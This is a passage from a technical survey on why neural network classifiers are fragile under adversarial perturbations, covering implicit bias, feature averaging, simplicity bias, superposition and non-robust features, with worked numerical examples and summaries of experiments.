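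Training might reach neither network, but Vardi and colleagues also prove a theorem about every stationary point. They assume that the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another and have length √d, where d is the number of coordinates. If there are m examples and each class has a fixed share of them, a single vector of length at most of order √(d/m) flips the prediction on every training example when it is subtracted from positive examples and added to negative ones. The result holds for any width and any starting weights, provided gradient flow reaches a low enough loss. A network like A withstands perturbations of order √d.

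The proof uses the fact that, at a stationary point, each neuron's weight vector is a weighted sum of the training inputs that activate it. In positive neurons, which count towards the positive class, each example's coefficient has the same sign as its label. The attack vector is a multiple of the sum of all positive examples minus the sum of all negative ones. Because the examples are nearly perpendicular, subtracting this vector lowers the input to every positive neuron and raises the input to every negative neuron. Some negative neurons may start with inputs slightly below zero, but a small part of the perturbation brings them up to zero and the rest switches them on.

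The theorem applies only to small training sets, which for random inputs with 784 coordinates means a handful of examples. Vardi and colleagues therefore trained networks on up to d^1.5 random examples, or about 31,600 when d is 1,000. A perturbation in the same direction, much shorter than √d, still flipped the classification of every example whose margin was within 10% of the smallest, and at least 92% of the examples had margins in that range. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

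### Clustered data and unseen inputs

Those results concern robustness on the training examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended them to new inputs. The data form k clusters in d dimensions, and all examples in a cluster have the same label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, and Gaussian noise scatters the examples around them.

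A robust network for these data has one neuron per cluster, each with an offset that keeps it off for inputs from other clusters. Frei and colleagues prove that changing this network's prediction on a typical new input requires a perturbation longer than √d/8.

They also prove that every stationary point of the maximum-margin problem classifies nearly all new inputs correctly, as long as the training set is large enough to include every cluster. However, a single perturbation of length order √(d/k) flips nearly all of these predictions. It points along the sum of the positive centres minus the sum of the negative centres, so only its sign depends on the input, and it works for any stationary point that training reaches. This could help explain why real universal perturbations work on many images and transfer between networks.

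A linear classifier shows where √(d/k) comes from. Its weights are the sum of the positive centres minus the sum of the negative ones, divided by d. It classifies the data correctly with a margin of about 1, and its slope is about √(k/d), so a perturbation of size about √(d/k) can change its answer. Its score is sensitive to changes along all k centres, whereas the robust network's score is sensitive only to the centre of the input's own cluster. Frei and colleagues show that the stationary points, although nonlinear, share the linear classifier's sensitivity to all k directions.

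When the clusters are tight, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, resists perturbations of order √d, so the data don't make this outcome inevitable. Widening the network doesn't solve the problem, since the theorem holds at any width.

The conditions on the data are strict. If the centres are exactly perpendicular and the noise has standard deviation 1/√d per coordinate, ten clusters require about 3,400 coordinates. If the standard deviation is 1, even two clusters require more than a million. The theorem also describes the limit of infinitely long training, and training can approach that limit very slowly. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, note that the distance to the limit may shrink only as fast as 1/log t, where t is the training time, so halving the distance would require squaring the training time.

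### Two averages or a hundred centres

Frei and colleagues prove that the trained network is fragile but don't describe the network itself. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, propose a specific description, which makes the comparison with the robust network much more concrete.

Suppose the data form K = 100 subclasses with perpendicular centres of length 1. Fifty subclasses are in the positive class and fifty in the negative class, and the training labels give only the class, not the subclass. We can choose the coordinates so that centre k is 1 at coordinate k and 0 elsewhere. We call a coordinate positive or negative according to the class of its centre.

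The fragile classifier has two neurons, each aligned with the average of one class's centres:

F(x) = ReLU(sum of the positive coordinates) − ReLU(sum of the negative coordinates).

At a positive centre, F equals 1. Lowering every positive coordinate by 0.01 and raising every negative one by 0.01 gives a perturbation of length 0.01 × √100 = 0.1. The first sum falls from 1 to 0.5 and the second rises from 0 to 0.5, so the classes tie. In general, the critical radius is 1/√K, so it shrinks as the number of subclasses grows.

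The robust classifier has a neuron for every centre and raises each neuron's output to a power p of at least 2. With p = 2, the negative coordinates in the same attack contribute only 50 × 0.0001 = 0.005. An attacker could reach a tie by lowering the true centre's coordinate by 0.5 and raising one coordinate of the opposite class by 0.5. That perturbation has a length of 0.71, and no shorter one works. No classifier can do better at every centre, because 0.71 is half the distance between two centres.

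Aligning neurons with the centres is not enough on its own. Without either the power or an offset like the one in network A, an attacker can combine tiny changes to all fifty negative coordinates and reach a tie at a radius of 1/√51, or about 0.14.

| Classifier | Distinct neuron directions | Critical ℓ2 radius at a centre |
|---|---|---|
| Class averages, ReLU | 2 | 0.10 |
| Subclass centres, ReLU without offsets | 100 | 0.14 |
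| Subclass centres, ReLU(2x_k − 1) | 100 | 0.50 |
| Subclass centres, ReLU to a power of 2 or more | 100 | **0.71** |

F is the simplest of the four networks by the number of directions it uses, since its first weight matrix has rank two and the others have rank 100. Activation sparsity gives a different ranking. At a centre, the network with offsets has one active neuron out of 100, and the other 99 stay off until the perturbation reaches a length of 0.5. A simple network can therefore be the most fragile or among the most robust, depending on the measure of simplicity.

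Min and Vidal's theorem extends the radii of 0.10 and 0.71 to inputs scattered around the centres. With D input coordinates and a total noise variance of α², it is informative when D/α² is much larger than K² log K, which is about 46,000 for K = 100 subclasses. But the theorem covers only classifiers that Min and Vidal wrote down by hand. The claim that training reaches these classifiers is a conjecture. According to this conjecture, gradient flow from very small starting weights leads to F for an ordinary ReLU network, and to the robust classifier when p is at least 3 but not too large.

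### A different activation function

Min and Vidal's modified activation, the polynomial ReLU, replaces a neuron's output ReLU(w·x) with

ReLU(w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1).

For an input of length 1, this equals the ordinary output multiplied by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between w and x. The neuron therefore responds much less to inputs that are far from the direction of w.

The change also affects a neuron's direction. When the starting weights are tiny, neurons rotate early in training but hardly grow. A neuron that counts towards the positive class turns towards a weighted sum of the positive examples that activate it and away from the negative ones. Each example's weight in the sum is proportional to that same power of the cosine. Suppose a neuron's cosines with two positive centres are 0.6 and 0.2. In an ordinary ReLU network the two centres have equal weight, so the neuron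 turns towards their average. With p = 3 the weights are 0.36 and 0.04, a ratio of 9 to 1, and the neuron turns towards the nearer centre. With p = 2 the weights are in the same ratio as the cosines, so turning doesn't change that ratio, which may explain why the conjecture starts at p = 3.

Min and Vidal prove part of this for a training set that contains only the exact centres. During the early phase of training, when p = 1, a positive neuron already close to the class average stays close to it. When p is 3 or more, a neuron that isn't already close can't become close during this phase. The proof doesn't cover the end of training.

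Training found the simple solution in a simulation with 2,000 neurons, ten subclasses and 1,000 dimensions, starting from weights of about 10⁻⁷. With p = 1, the neurons with appreciable weight pointed along the two class averages, while with p = 3 they pointed along all ten subclass centres. The p = 3 network was much more robust to ℓ2 PGD attacks than the p = 1 network.

On real data, Min and Vidal used ordinary starting weights. One network with 500 hidden neurons learned to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, so each digit was a natural subclass. As p increased, robust accuracy under a version of PGD with automatic step sizes rose, and accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly. But the neurons didn't learn individual digits, so the theory doesn't fully explain the gain. They point instead to the hidden outputs, which varied in more directions when p was larger.

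The same trend appeared when 256 categories of photographs were grouped arbitrarily into ten classes, using features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The polynomial networks were also more robust to several types of attack when recognising all ten MNIST digits, a task without hidden subclasses. A high power can make gradients very small, so attacks that don't rely on gradients would be an especially useful check.

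### Feature averaging under gradient descent

Li and colleagues proved the ReLU half of the conjecture in a closely related setting. Their theorem applies to ordinary gradient descent after a finite number of steps, so it doesn't rely on slow convergence to a stationary point. Every positive neuron ends up close to a common multiple of the sum of the positive cluster centres, and every negative neuron does the same with the negative centres. Li and colleagues call this outcome "feature averaging", where each cluster centre is a feature. The network classifies almost all new inputs correctly, but its robust accuracy is almost zero at a radius of order √(d/k).

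The proof assumes exactly perpendicular centres, classes with similar numbers of clusters, very small starting weights and a second layer that stays fixed. It also requires the number of coordinates, d, to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. If we ignore constants, ten clusters would need ten billion coordinates. Li and colleagues chose these conditions to simplify the calculations, and feature averaging also appeared in their simulation with ten clusters and only 3,072 coordinates.

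Li and colleagues then asked whether more detailed labels would help. Suppose each training example is labelled with its cluster number, and a network with k outputs learns to predict that number. Adding the predicted probabilities of the positive clusters and subtracting those of the negative clusters recovers the original two classes. They prove that gradient descent now aligns each neuron with a single cluster centre, and that the resulting two-class classifier withstands perturbations of order √d, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

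The labels don't guarantee this result by themselves. Li and colleagues construct another network in which each cluster's neuron adds that cluster's centre to the sum of all the centres in its class. The cluster's own centre therefore counts twice, which is enough to identify the right cluster with almost no training loss, but the network fails at a radius of order √(d/k). The theorem therefore depends on gradient descent's implicit bias towards separate features once the labels distinguish them, and here that bias helps robustness.

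On CIFAR-10, they grouped the first five classes together and the last five together. They then retrained only the last two layers of a network already trained on CIFAR-10, using either the two group labels or the ten class labels. With two labels, each weight vector was about equally similar to the average features of all five classes in its group, while with ten labels, each was similar mainly to the average features of one class. They also trained whole 18-layer networks from scratch on this task and on classifying MNIST digits as odd or even. On both tasks, and on synthetic data, the networks trained with ten labels had higher robust accuracy under ℓ2 PGD than those trained with two.

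These robustness tests converted ten outputs into two by adding and subtracting the raw scores, not the probabilities. For a two-layer network without offsets, with five clusters per class and centres of length 1, the critical radius is 0.32 for class averages and 0.41 for separate centres with raw scores. If the network is confident, using probabilities raises the second figure to almost 0.71, because the largest score then decides the class. On the synthetic data, the comparison may therefore understate what detailed labels can achieve.

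### Relying on the simplest feature

In clustered data, each input contains one feature, and the trained network is sensitive to every feature in the dataset. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studied data in which every input contains many features, each sufficient to predict the label. Networks trained on this data used only the simplest feature.

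Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by how many linear pieces a decision boundary needs to make full use of it. A "linear" coordinate needs only one, because positive examples lie on one side of zero and negative examples on the other. In a "5-slab" coordinate, the classes alternate along five intervals, so the boundary needs four pieces.

Shah and colleagues' main synthetic dataset has one linear coordinate and 49 5-slab coordinates. They shuffled coordinates across examples to find out which ones the networks used. Shuffling all 49 slab coordinates left the networks' ranking of positive over negative examples perfect, but shuffling the linear coordinate reduced it to chance. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way. The networks could learn the slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy on data without the linear coordinate.

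The same thing happened with images. Shah and colleagues placed an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, always pairing 0 with a car and 1 with a truck. Four standard architectures relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy using the photographs alone.

A classifier that combined all d coordinates would have a margin in input space of order √d, because an attacker would have to change many features at once, but a classifier that uses only one coordinate fails under a perturbation of constant length. Shah and colleagues confirmed this weakness by computing universal perturbations, each of which was more than 99% in the simplest feature. Neither averaging several networks nor adversarial training made the networks use the complex features, though adversarial training improved robustness somewhat.

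Simplicity bias can also lower ordinary accuracy. In another dataset, the linear coordinate could predict at most 95% of labels, while each of the others, all 7-slabs, could predict 100%. Even after a search over training settings, the networks still relied on the linear coordinate and reached about 95% test accuracy.

Shah and colleagues prove the effect for a smaller dataset with one linear coordinate, one 3-slab coordinate and pure noise in the rest. They train only the hidden layer of a one-hidden-layer network, starting from small weights and using the hinge loss, which is zero once an example's margin reaches 1. After a constant number of steps, the weights on the linear coordinate are larger than those on the slab coordinate by a factor of at least order √d. The evidence for deeper networks is experimental and comes from data designed to contain a very simple feature.

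Sparsity helped the linear classifiers in the earlier worked example because the sparse ones kept the pixels with the strongest signal. Simplicity bias selects features by the shape of the boundary they need, regardless of how far an attacker must move an input to cross it. Shah and colleagues report that this bias persists even when the linear feature has a much smaller margin than the slab feature.

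### The feature-compression argument

In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) make the broader claim that networks are fragile because they use only a small part of the difference between classes. The researchers compare a network with a minimum-distance classifier, which assigns an input to the class of the closest data point.

Their basic example has d data points in d dimensions, with independent standard Gaussian coordinates. Every point is its own class, and the network must output exactly 1 for the correct class and 0 for all the others. Two points are typically about √(2d) apart, so the minimum-distance classifier tolerates perturbations of about √(2d)/2, or 19.8 when d is 784.

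If the network is linear, the weight vector for each class must be perpendicular to the other d − 1 points, which leaves only one possible direction. A data point has a length of about √d, but its component along this direction typically has size 1, and the network ignores the rest. To swap the scores of two classes, an attacker needs a perturbation with a root-mean-square length of 2, regardless of d, and half that length produces a tie. The network is therefore less robust than the minimum-distance classifier by a factor of order √d.

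This argument depends heavily on the network being linear. Gao and colleagues state the theorem for a network with an activation function, but their proof leaves the function out and multiplies the weight matrices directly. With ReLUs and offsets, the conclusion can fail. Random Gaussian points are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, so a network like A, with a separate output for each neuron, can produce the required scores and still withstand perturbations of order √d.

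Another theorem by Gao and colleagues allows 2^d data points, each a fixed random matrix times a list of d signs, with the last sign as the label. A linear network that outputs exactly ±1 again uses a single direction, and a perturbation of constant length flips its output. They tested this with 12 dimensions by training 50 linear networks with one hidden layer. Twenty classified every point correctly, and 18 of those had weights close to the predicted direction. For these 18, the predicted average robustness relative to the minimum-distance classifier was 0.33, and the measured value was 0.36.

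For nonlinear networks, the analysis approximates the two class scores as linear near an input. Under this approximation, an attacker needs to reproduce only the part of the class difference that lies along the gradients of the two scores. If those gradients were random and independent of the class difference, that part would be smaller than the whole by a factor of order √d. But independence is a strong assumption, because training adjusts the gradients to make the scores respond to differences between classes.

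Gao and colleagues also attacked an ImageNet network on four photographs of English springer spaniels. Perturbations 6–8% as long as half the distance to the nearest Afghan hound photograph changed the label to Afghan hound. That distance is weak evidence of how robust a classifier could be, since two photographs can differ in background, pose and lighting as well as breed.

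## Are adversarial examples caused by features that share dimensions?

Feature averaging made networks fragile because each neuron responded to many cluster centres at once. Neurons can also mix features because training leaves a trace of every feature in each neuron, or because the network has more features to represent than dimensions. Either kind of mixing is enough to create adversarial examples in simple models, but it is much less clear how much of the fragility of real image classifiers it explains.

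### Inputs built from a few features

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, studied inputs of the form

x = Mz + ξ.

The columns of the dictionary M are d perpendicular unit vectors, one for each feature. The vector z holds the strength of each feature, and ξ is noise. Each input contains only a few features, so only about k of the d entries of z are non-zero, with k smaller than √d. Many of the non-zero entries have a size of about 1/√k. The label is the sign of w\*·z, and all the entries of w\* have roughly the same size, so every feature matters about equally for the label.

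For example, suppose d is 10,000, k is 64, each feature is a single coordinate and every entry of w\* is 1. One input has 36 coordinates at 0.125, 28 at −0.125 and the rest at zero. Its length is 1, and its coordinates add up to 1, so the label is positive.

A linear classifier that adds up the coordinates classifies this example correctly, but lowering every coordinate by 0.0001, a perturbation of length only 0.01, brings the sum to zero. Setting most of the weights to zero wouldn't help, because the classifier would miss most of the features that determine the label. Allen-Zhu and Li show that ℓ2 perturbations of order 1/√d defeat any linear classifier in this model.

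A more robust classifier computes, for each feature,

ReLU(x_j − b) − ReLU(−x_j − b),

and adds up the results. Each term is zero while x_j is between −b and b. With b = 0.0625, the 9,936 absent features contribute nothing, and small changes to them have no effect. The score of the example input is now 0.5, and the shortest perturbation that brings it to zero has a length of 0.0625, about six times as long as before. In general, the tolerance is of order 1/√k, which is the best that any classifier can achieve here, up to a constant factor.

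The thresholds also remove noise. If every coordinate has noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the noise vector is about as long as the signal. The noise in the plain sum then has a standard deviation of 1, as large as the score, compared with only about 0.08 in the thresholded sum.

A simpler classifier can be provably less robust. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that polynomials of any fixed degree have a robust error of about one half or more under ℓ∞ perturbations far smaller than those a trained ReLU network can resist. The same holds for the neural tangent kernel, an approximation in which the hidden features stay at their random starting values. Neither can reliably set small values to zero while leaving large ones unchanged.

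### What ordinary training leaves in each neuron

Gradient descent on unperturbed data doesn't find the robust classifier. Allen-Zhu and Li study a two-layer ReLU network trained from small random weights. Early in training, many neurons each grow towards the single feature they matched slightly better at the start. Later, such a neuron's weight vector is roughly that feature plus a sum of all the other features, each multiplied by k/d and given the sign of its effect on the label. They call this sum a "dense mixture".

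In the example, each neuron has a weight of 1 on its own coordinate and about 0.0064 on each of the other 9,999. On the unaltered input, the mixture adds about 0.006 to a neuron's input. But if an attacker lowers every coordinate by 0.00022, each neuron's input falls by about 0.014, almost entirely because of the mixture. Across the 64 active neurons, this brings the score to zero. The perturbation has a length of 0.022, about a third of what the network could withstand without the mixtures.

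The mixtures build up because each gradient step moves the weights towards directions that correlate with the label. The sum of all the features, weighted by w\*, always correlates with the label, because the label is the sign of that sum. Ordinary inputs contain too few features to activate the mixtures much, so the mixtures have little effect on the training loss and gradient descent does little to remove them. Even a network that starts with pure features acquires mixtures if ordinary training continues.

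Adversarial training does remove them, a process that Allen-Zhu and Li call "feature purification". They prove that, for a range of perturbation sizes just below 1/√k, the ordinary network has almost no robust accuracy, and that adversarial training from the same weights raises it to nearly 100%. The guarantee covers every perturbation of that size, even if training used only a one-step attack. Adversarial training changes the weights by only a small fraction of their total squared length.

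Overfitting can't be the cause, since the theorem holds with unlimited training data and a penalty on the weights. The attack direction depends only on the data, so the same perturbation works on independently trained networks. But the proof uses a simplified form of training, in which the second layer stays fixed and the thresholds rise on a prescribed schedule.

### Purification in AlexNet and ResNets

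Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the same effects in networks trained on CIFAR-10. In selected layers of a ResNet-34, adversarial training left most weight vectors pointing in similar directions, yet robust accuracy rose from 0% to over 42% under an ℓ2 PGD attack, while accuracy on unperturbed images fell from above 80% to above 65%. Ordinary training left the network vulnerable even when its early layers were robust. When they froze those layers at robust weights and trained only the later ones on unperturbed images, robust accuracy was still 0%.

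They also used the Lasso to rebuild images from the first-layer filters of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Good reconstructions needed at most about 4% of the coefficients with adversarially trained filters, fewer than with ordinary filters. Perturbations that fooled ordinary networks were harder to rebuild with few coefficients than those that fooled robust networks, as one would expect if the perturbations that fooled ordinary networks exploited dense mixtures.

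These experiments fit the theory but can't confirm it the way the toy model can. Measuring how much of each "wrong" feature a real neuron contains would require the true dictionary of natural images, which nobody knows.

### Three features in two dimensions

In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, the features are perpendicular and do not outnumber the dimensions, so the mixtures come from gradient descent alone. Many researchers think real networks exhibit superposition, meaning they represent far more features than they have dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap.

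Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features along the directions

v_1 = (1, 0), v_2 = (0, 1), v_3 = (0.71, 0.71).

The layer's activation is the sum of the feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. To read a feature's strength, the next layer takes the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the readings for features 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 0 and 0.71. The 0.71 is interference, since feature 3 is absent. A ReLU with an offset of −0.75 removes this interference and reduces the reading for feature 1 to 0.25.

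This works as long as the features rarely occur together. If features 1 and 2 both have strength 0.6 and feature 3 is absent, the readings for features 1 and 2 are 0.6, and the ReLU sets both to zero. The reading for feature 3 is 0.85, which passes the threshold, so the next layer receives a signal only for feature 3.

With more features, an attacker can produce a large false reading of one target feature by making tiny changes to the others. If 100 features are spread as evenly as possible over 20 dimensions, a typical pair overlaps by about 0.2 in absolute value. Changing each of the other 99 features by 0.05, in whichever direction raises the target's reading, raises it by about 99 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 1. This perturbation has an ℓ2 length of about 0.5, half that of changing the target feature by 1. If the directions were random, the changes would mostly cancel and shift the reading by only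 about 0.1.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that an attacker can make this kind of interference arbitrarily large, subject to the perturbation limit. In a single linear layer, that limit restricts the interference quite tightly. If M features have unit-length directions spread evenly over n dimensions, the squared overlaps of any one feature with all M features, itself included, add up to M/n. A perturbation of length ε can therefore change a feature's reading by at most ε√(M/n). In the example, that is about 2.2 times the largest change possible without overlap. Larger effects would have to build up over several layers.

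### Tests in toy models

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first reported a link in trained networks between superposition, where features share dimensions, and vulnerability to adversarial examples. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. The paper leaves open how much of this carries over to adversarial examples in practice.

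Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with a stronger gradient attack. Their network compresses 100 input features into 20 dimensions, then reconstructs them with a ReLU layer. They varied feature density, the probability that each feature is non-zero, from 1 down to 0.1. Lower density led to more features per dimension and larger reconstruction errors under attack.

In one exception, vulnerability dipped when the network arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. In such a pair, activating one feature pushes the reading of the other below zero, and the ReLU sets it to zero. Vulnerability therefore depends on how features are arranged as well as how much they overlap.

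Changing the density also changes the inputs, which makes the comparison between networks less controlled. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should work against their result, because an attack has fewer open ReLUs to act through when fewer features are active. They also ran the experiment in the other direction, and found that adversarial training at the same densities reduced the number of features per dimension. In the networks they compared in detail, it halved the average overlap.

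Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested classification instead of reconstruction. Each input contains pieces of evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence in total. A linear network has to pass this information through a bottleneck with fewer dimensions than classes. If W maps the input to the bottleneck and u_c is the direction that scores class c, a perturbation δ changes the gap between target class t and source class s by (u_t − u_s)·Wδ. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the best ℓ2 attack is proportional to

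Wᵀ(u_t − u_s).

Each class's input thus changes in proportion to the overlap between that class's direction and the difference between the two competing classes' directions. In the three-direction example, an attack from class 1 to class 2 does not change class 3's input, because v_3 is perpendicular to v_2 − v_1. If v_3 were (0.71, −0.71) instead, the same attack would change class 3's input strongly, so different perturbations would fool the network even though its rank would be the same.

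PGD attacks closely matched the formula, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. This match supports superposition less than it might seem to, because the formula is the gradient of the score difference, which PGD would follow in any linear network. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Arora et al. (2026) also caution that an attack formula alone doesn't establish that superposition causes the vulnerability.

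Removing the bottleneck is a better test. With as many dimensions as classes, the network gave each class its own perpendicular direction, and 1,000 attempts produced no perturbation that changed the prediction without also changing the correct answer. With a bottleneck, robust accuracy fell as the crowding increased:

| Bottleneck | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
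|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes makes the task harder in itself, but that can't be the whole explanation, because robust accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions and 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions.

Overlap can also explain why attacks transfer. Rotating every direction in the bottleneck together leaves the best attack unchanged, so two networks with the same arrangement of features share the same weaknesses. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks from different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations among the inputs forced nearly the same arrangement each time, 98% of attacks transferred.

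### Does interference make real classifiers fragile?

Stevinson and colleagues then added bottlenecks to vision transformers, just before the layer that computes the class scores. An attack that makes the model classify a truck as a car also changes the scores of other classes, such as horse and ship. On CIFAR-10, the overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89 when the bottleneck had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. With two dimensions, some side effects are unavoidable, because ten scores that depend on only two numbers can't change independently.

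The overlaps did not determine how fragile the networks were. Widening the bottleneck from two to ten dimensions reduced the average overlap from 0.61 to 0.12 and raised ordinary accuracy from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under a small ℓ∞ attack of 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Of the images classified correctly without an attack, 15% were still classified correctly under attack with the wider bottleneck, compared with 20% with the narrower one. Interference in the final layer therefore helps explain which perturbations work, but removing most of it did not make the network robust. The main weakness could still be superposition in earlier layers, or something else. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

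Researchers have to estimate superposition indirectly in the earlier layers because they don't know the true features. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each activation as a combination of a few of them. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks that had been adversarially trained at different ℓ2 limits. More robust networks had smaller reconstruction error at a given sparsity, which they interpret as less superposition. PGD perturbations also activated more dictionary features than unaltered images did, 2.8 times as many in the last of the four stages they examined.

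Both results are consistent with the superposition account, but neither rules out other explanations. Activations that vary in fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct, regardless of how the features were arranged. The experiment also changes robustness and measures a proxy for superposition. Nobody has yet changed superposition in a real network and measured the effect on robustness.

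Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found a less uniform pattern. They also used sparse autoencoders, but estimated the effective number of features in a layer from how evenly its activity is spread over the autoencoder's dictionary. This number is the exponential of the entropy, −Σ p_i log p_i, where p_i is feature i's share of the total activity. Four equally active features count as four, while one dominant feature and three faint ones count as little more than one.

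Adversarial training did not always reduce the number of features, as it should if it worked by reducing superposition. The number rose for two-class tasks, to as much as double. It often fell for ten-class tasks, by up to 60%, but wide networks gained features even on those tasks. This contradicts the claim that robustness requires fewer features. It doesn't fully settle whether robustness requires less overlap, because a wide layer may have room for more features without increasing their overlap.

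### Which features does adversarial training drop?

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) examines which features disappear in the toy model of Gorton and Lewis. Elimadi multiplied 30 of the 100 input features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2, and called the weak ones non-robust. At each of four densities between 0.10 and 0.22, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At the two lowest densities, ordinary training kept all 100. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition because it discards non-robust features, leaving fewer to fit into the available dimensions.

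The design makes this outcome very likely. At a density of 0.10, the attack has a length of about 0.9, while a weak feature is never larger than 0.2, so an attacker can completely overwrite it. Dropping weak features also adds little to the training loss, because the loss is squared reconstruction error and an error of 0.2 adds 900 times less than an error of 6. The task has no labels, so the weak features can't be non-robust in the usual sense of predicting a label on ordinary inputs but not under attack. Elimadi acknowledges that the setup only approximates classification. He also chose the range of densities in which adversarial training consistently dropped more features, since the two methods behave similarly outside it.

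### Features with a single meaning

If overlap causes fragility, networks whose neurons each respond to one concept might be more robust. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared linear classifiers trained on ordinary features with classifiers trained on single-concept features. They obtained the single-concept features either by requiring features to be non-negative during pretraining or by applying a sparse autoencoder afterwards.

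Classifiers trained with correct labels from 100 ImageNet classes were almost equally accurate, at 66.8% with ordinary features and 66.7% with non-negative ones. When 90% of the training labels were wrong, accuracy was 34.4% with ordinary features and 48.1% with non-negative ones. Single-meaning features also helped when random noise corrupted the test images, as did similar methods when there were few training examples.

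The main experiments did not include adversarial attacks, and robustness to noise is only weak evidence of robustness to attacks. In the 100-feature example, random changes shifted a reading about a tenth as much as coordinated ones. An attack would also need to account for any step that sets activations to zero, because such steps interfered with attacks on earlier sparse defences.

### Two meanings of sparse features

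In the toy models, making features sparser increased superposition and vulnerability, which seems to contradict the idea that sparse, separate features make a network more robust.

Distinguishing how often features occur from how the network represents them resolves the contradiction. If each feature is present in half of all inputs, two unrelated features occur together in a quarter of them. If each is present in a tenth, they occur together in only one input in a hundred. Sharing dimensions then adds little to the average loss, so ordinary training packs in more features. But an attacker can still activate many of these features at once, however rarely that happens in the data. Rarity therefore creates the vulnerability only indirectly, by encouraging features to share dimensions.

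When there are enough dimensions for every feature, the rarity of features can make a classifier more robust. The thresholded classifier in Allen-Zhu and Li's model is robust because each input contains so few features that the classifier can ignore all the others.

### Real patterns that people can't see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed a rival explanation that starts from the data instead of the network. It defines a feature as any function f of the input, scaled to mean zero and variance 1. With labels y = ±1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, and robust if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for each input. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust, like the weak pixels in the earlier linear example. Each pixel's signal of 0.05 slightly predicts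 the class, but an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.1 reverses it.

Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any predictive feature, robust or not. Ilyas and colleagues argue that this is why networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. In one experiment, they perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. The new labels looked wrong to people, but a new network trained on these images still performed well on the original, correctly labelled test set. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help to recognise the new class in ordinary photographs.

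In the other experiment, they tried to remove non-robust features from the data. They began with an unrelated image and altered it until its activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network matched those of a training image. Ordinary training on the resulting images produced a classifier with good accuracy both with and without attacks. When they built the images with an ordinary network instead, the new classifier had almost no robustness.

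Gorton and Lewis think that superposition can also explain the relabelling experiment, because an attack activates combinations of features that are useful elsewhere. This explanation works only if the data influence which features overlap. If the overlaps were arbitrary, those features would have no consistent connection with the target class, and learning from them shouldn't help on ordinary images. Stevinson and colleagues found some support for the data's influence. On CIFAR-10, similar classes such as cats and dogs had overlapping directions, and the pattern was much the same in networks trained from different random starts. But when they started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, the arrangement became random.

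In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, the two accounts describe the same weakness. Without noise, the sum of all 10,000 coordinates predicts the label perfectly, but a perturbation of length 0.01 can reverse the prediction. The sum is therefore a useful non-robust feature, and its direction is also that of the dense mixtures. The data make this direction predictive, and gradient descent puts it in every neuron. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests a similar link in images, where some non-robust features may respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

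The accounts differ on what would make a network robust. If sharing dimensions were the only problem, giving every feature its own dimension would solve it, as it did in Stevinson and colleagues' toy classifier. Allen-Zhu and Li's network already has a dimension for every feature but is still fragile, because ordinary training doesn't discourage the use of predictive but fragile directions. Ilyas and colleagues' account also implies that extra dimensions wouldn't help unless training discouraged the use of non-robust features.

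Neither account has to explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues note that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not exploit non-robust features, so a network trained on them learns nothing that carries over to ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights.

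## Are simpler decision boundaries harder to attack?

A classifier that is nearly linear around an image may give an attacker fewer ways to reach another class. Researchers have tested this idea with three measures of a simple boundary: how densely linear regions are packed around the data, how strongly the loss curves, and how many classes the network has to separate. Robust networks are often simpler by these measures. But the measures don't limit how steeply the scores change, and a steep score can reach zero very close to an image.

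### A straight line can be fragile

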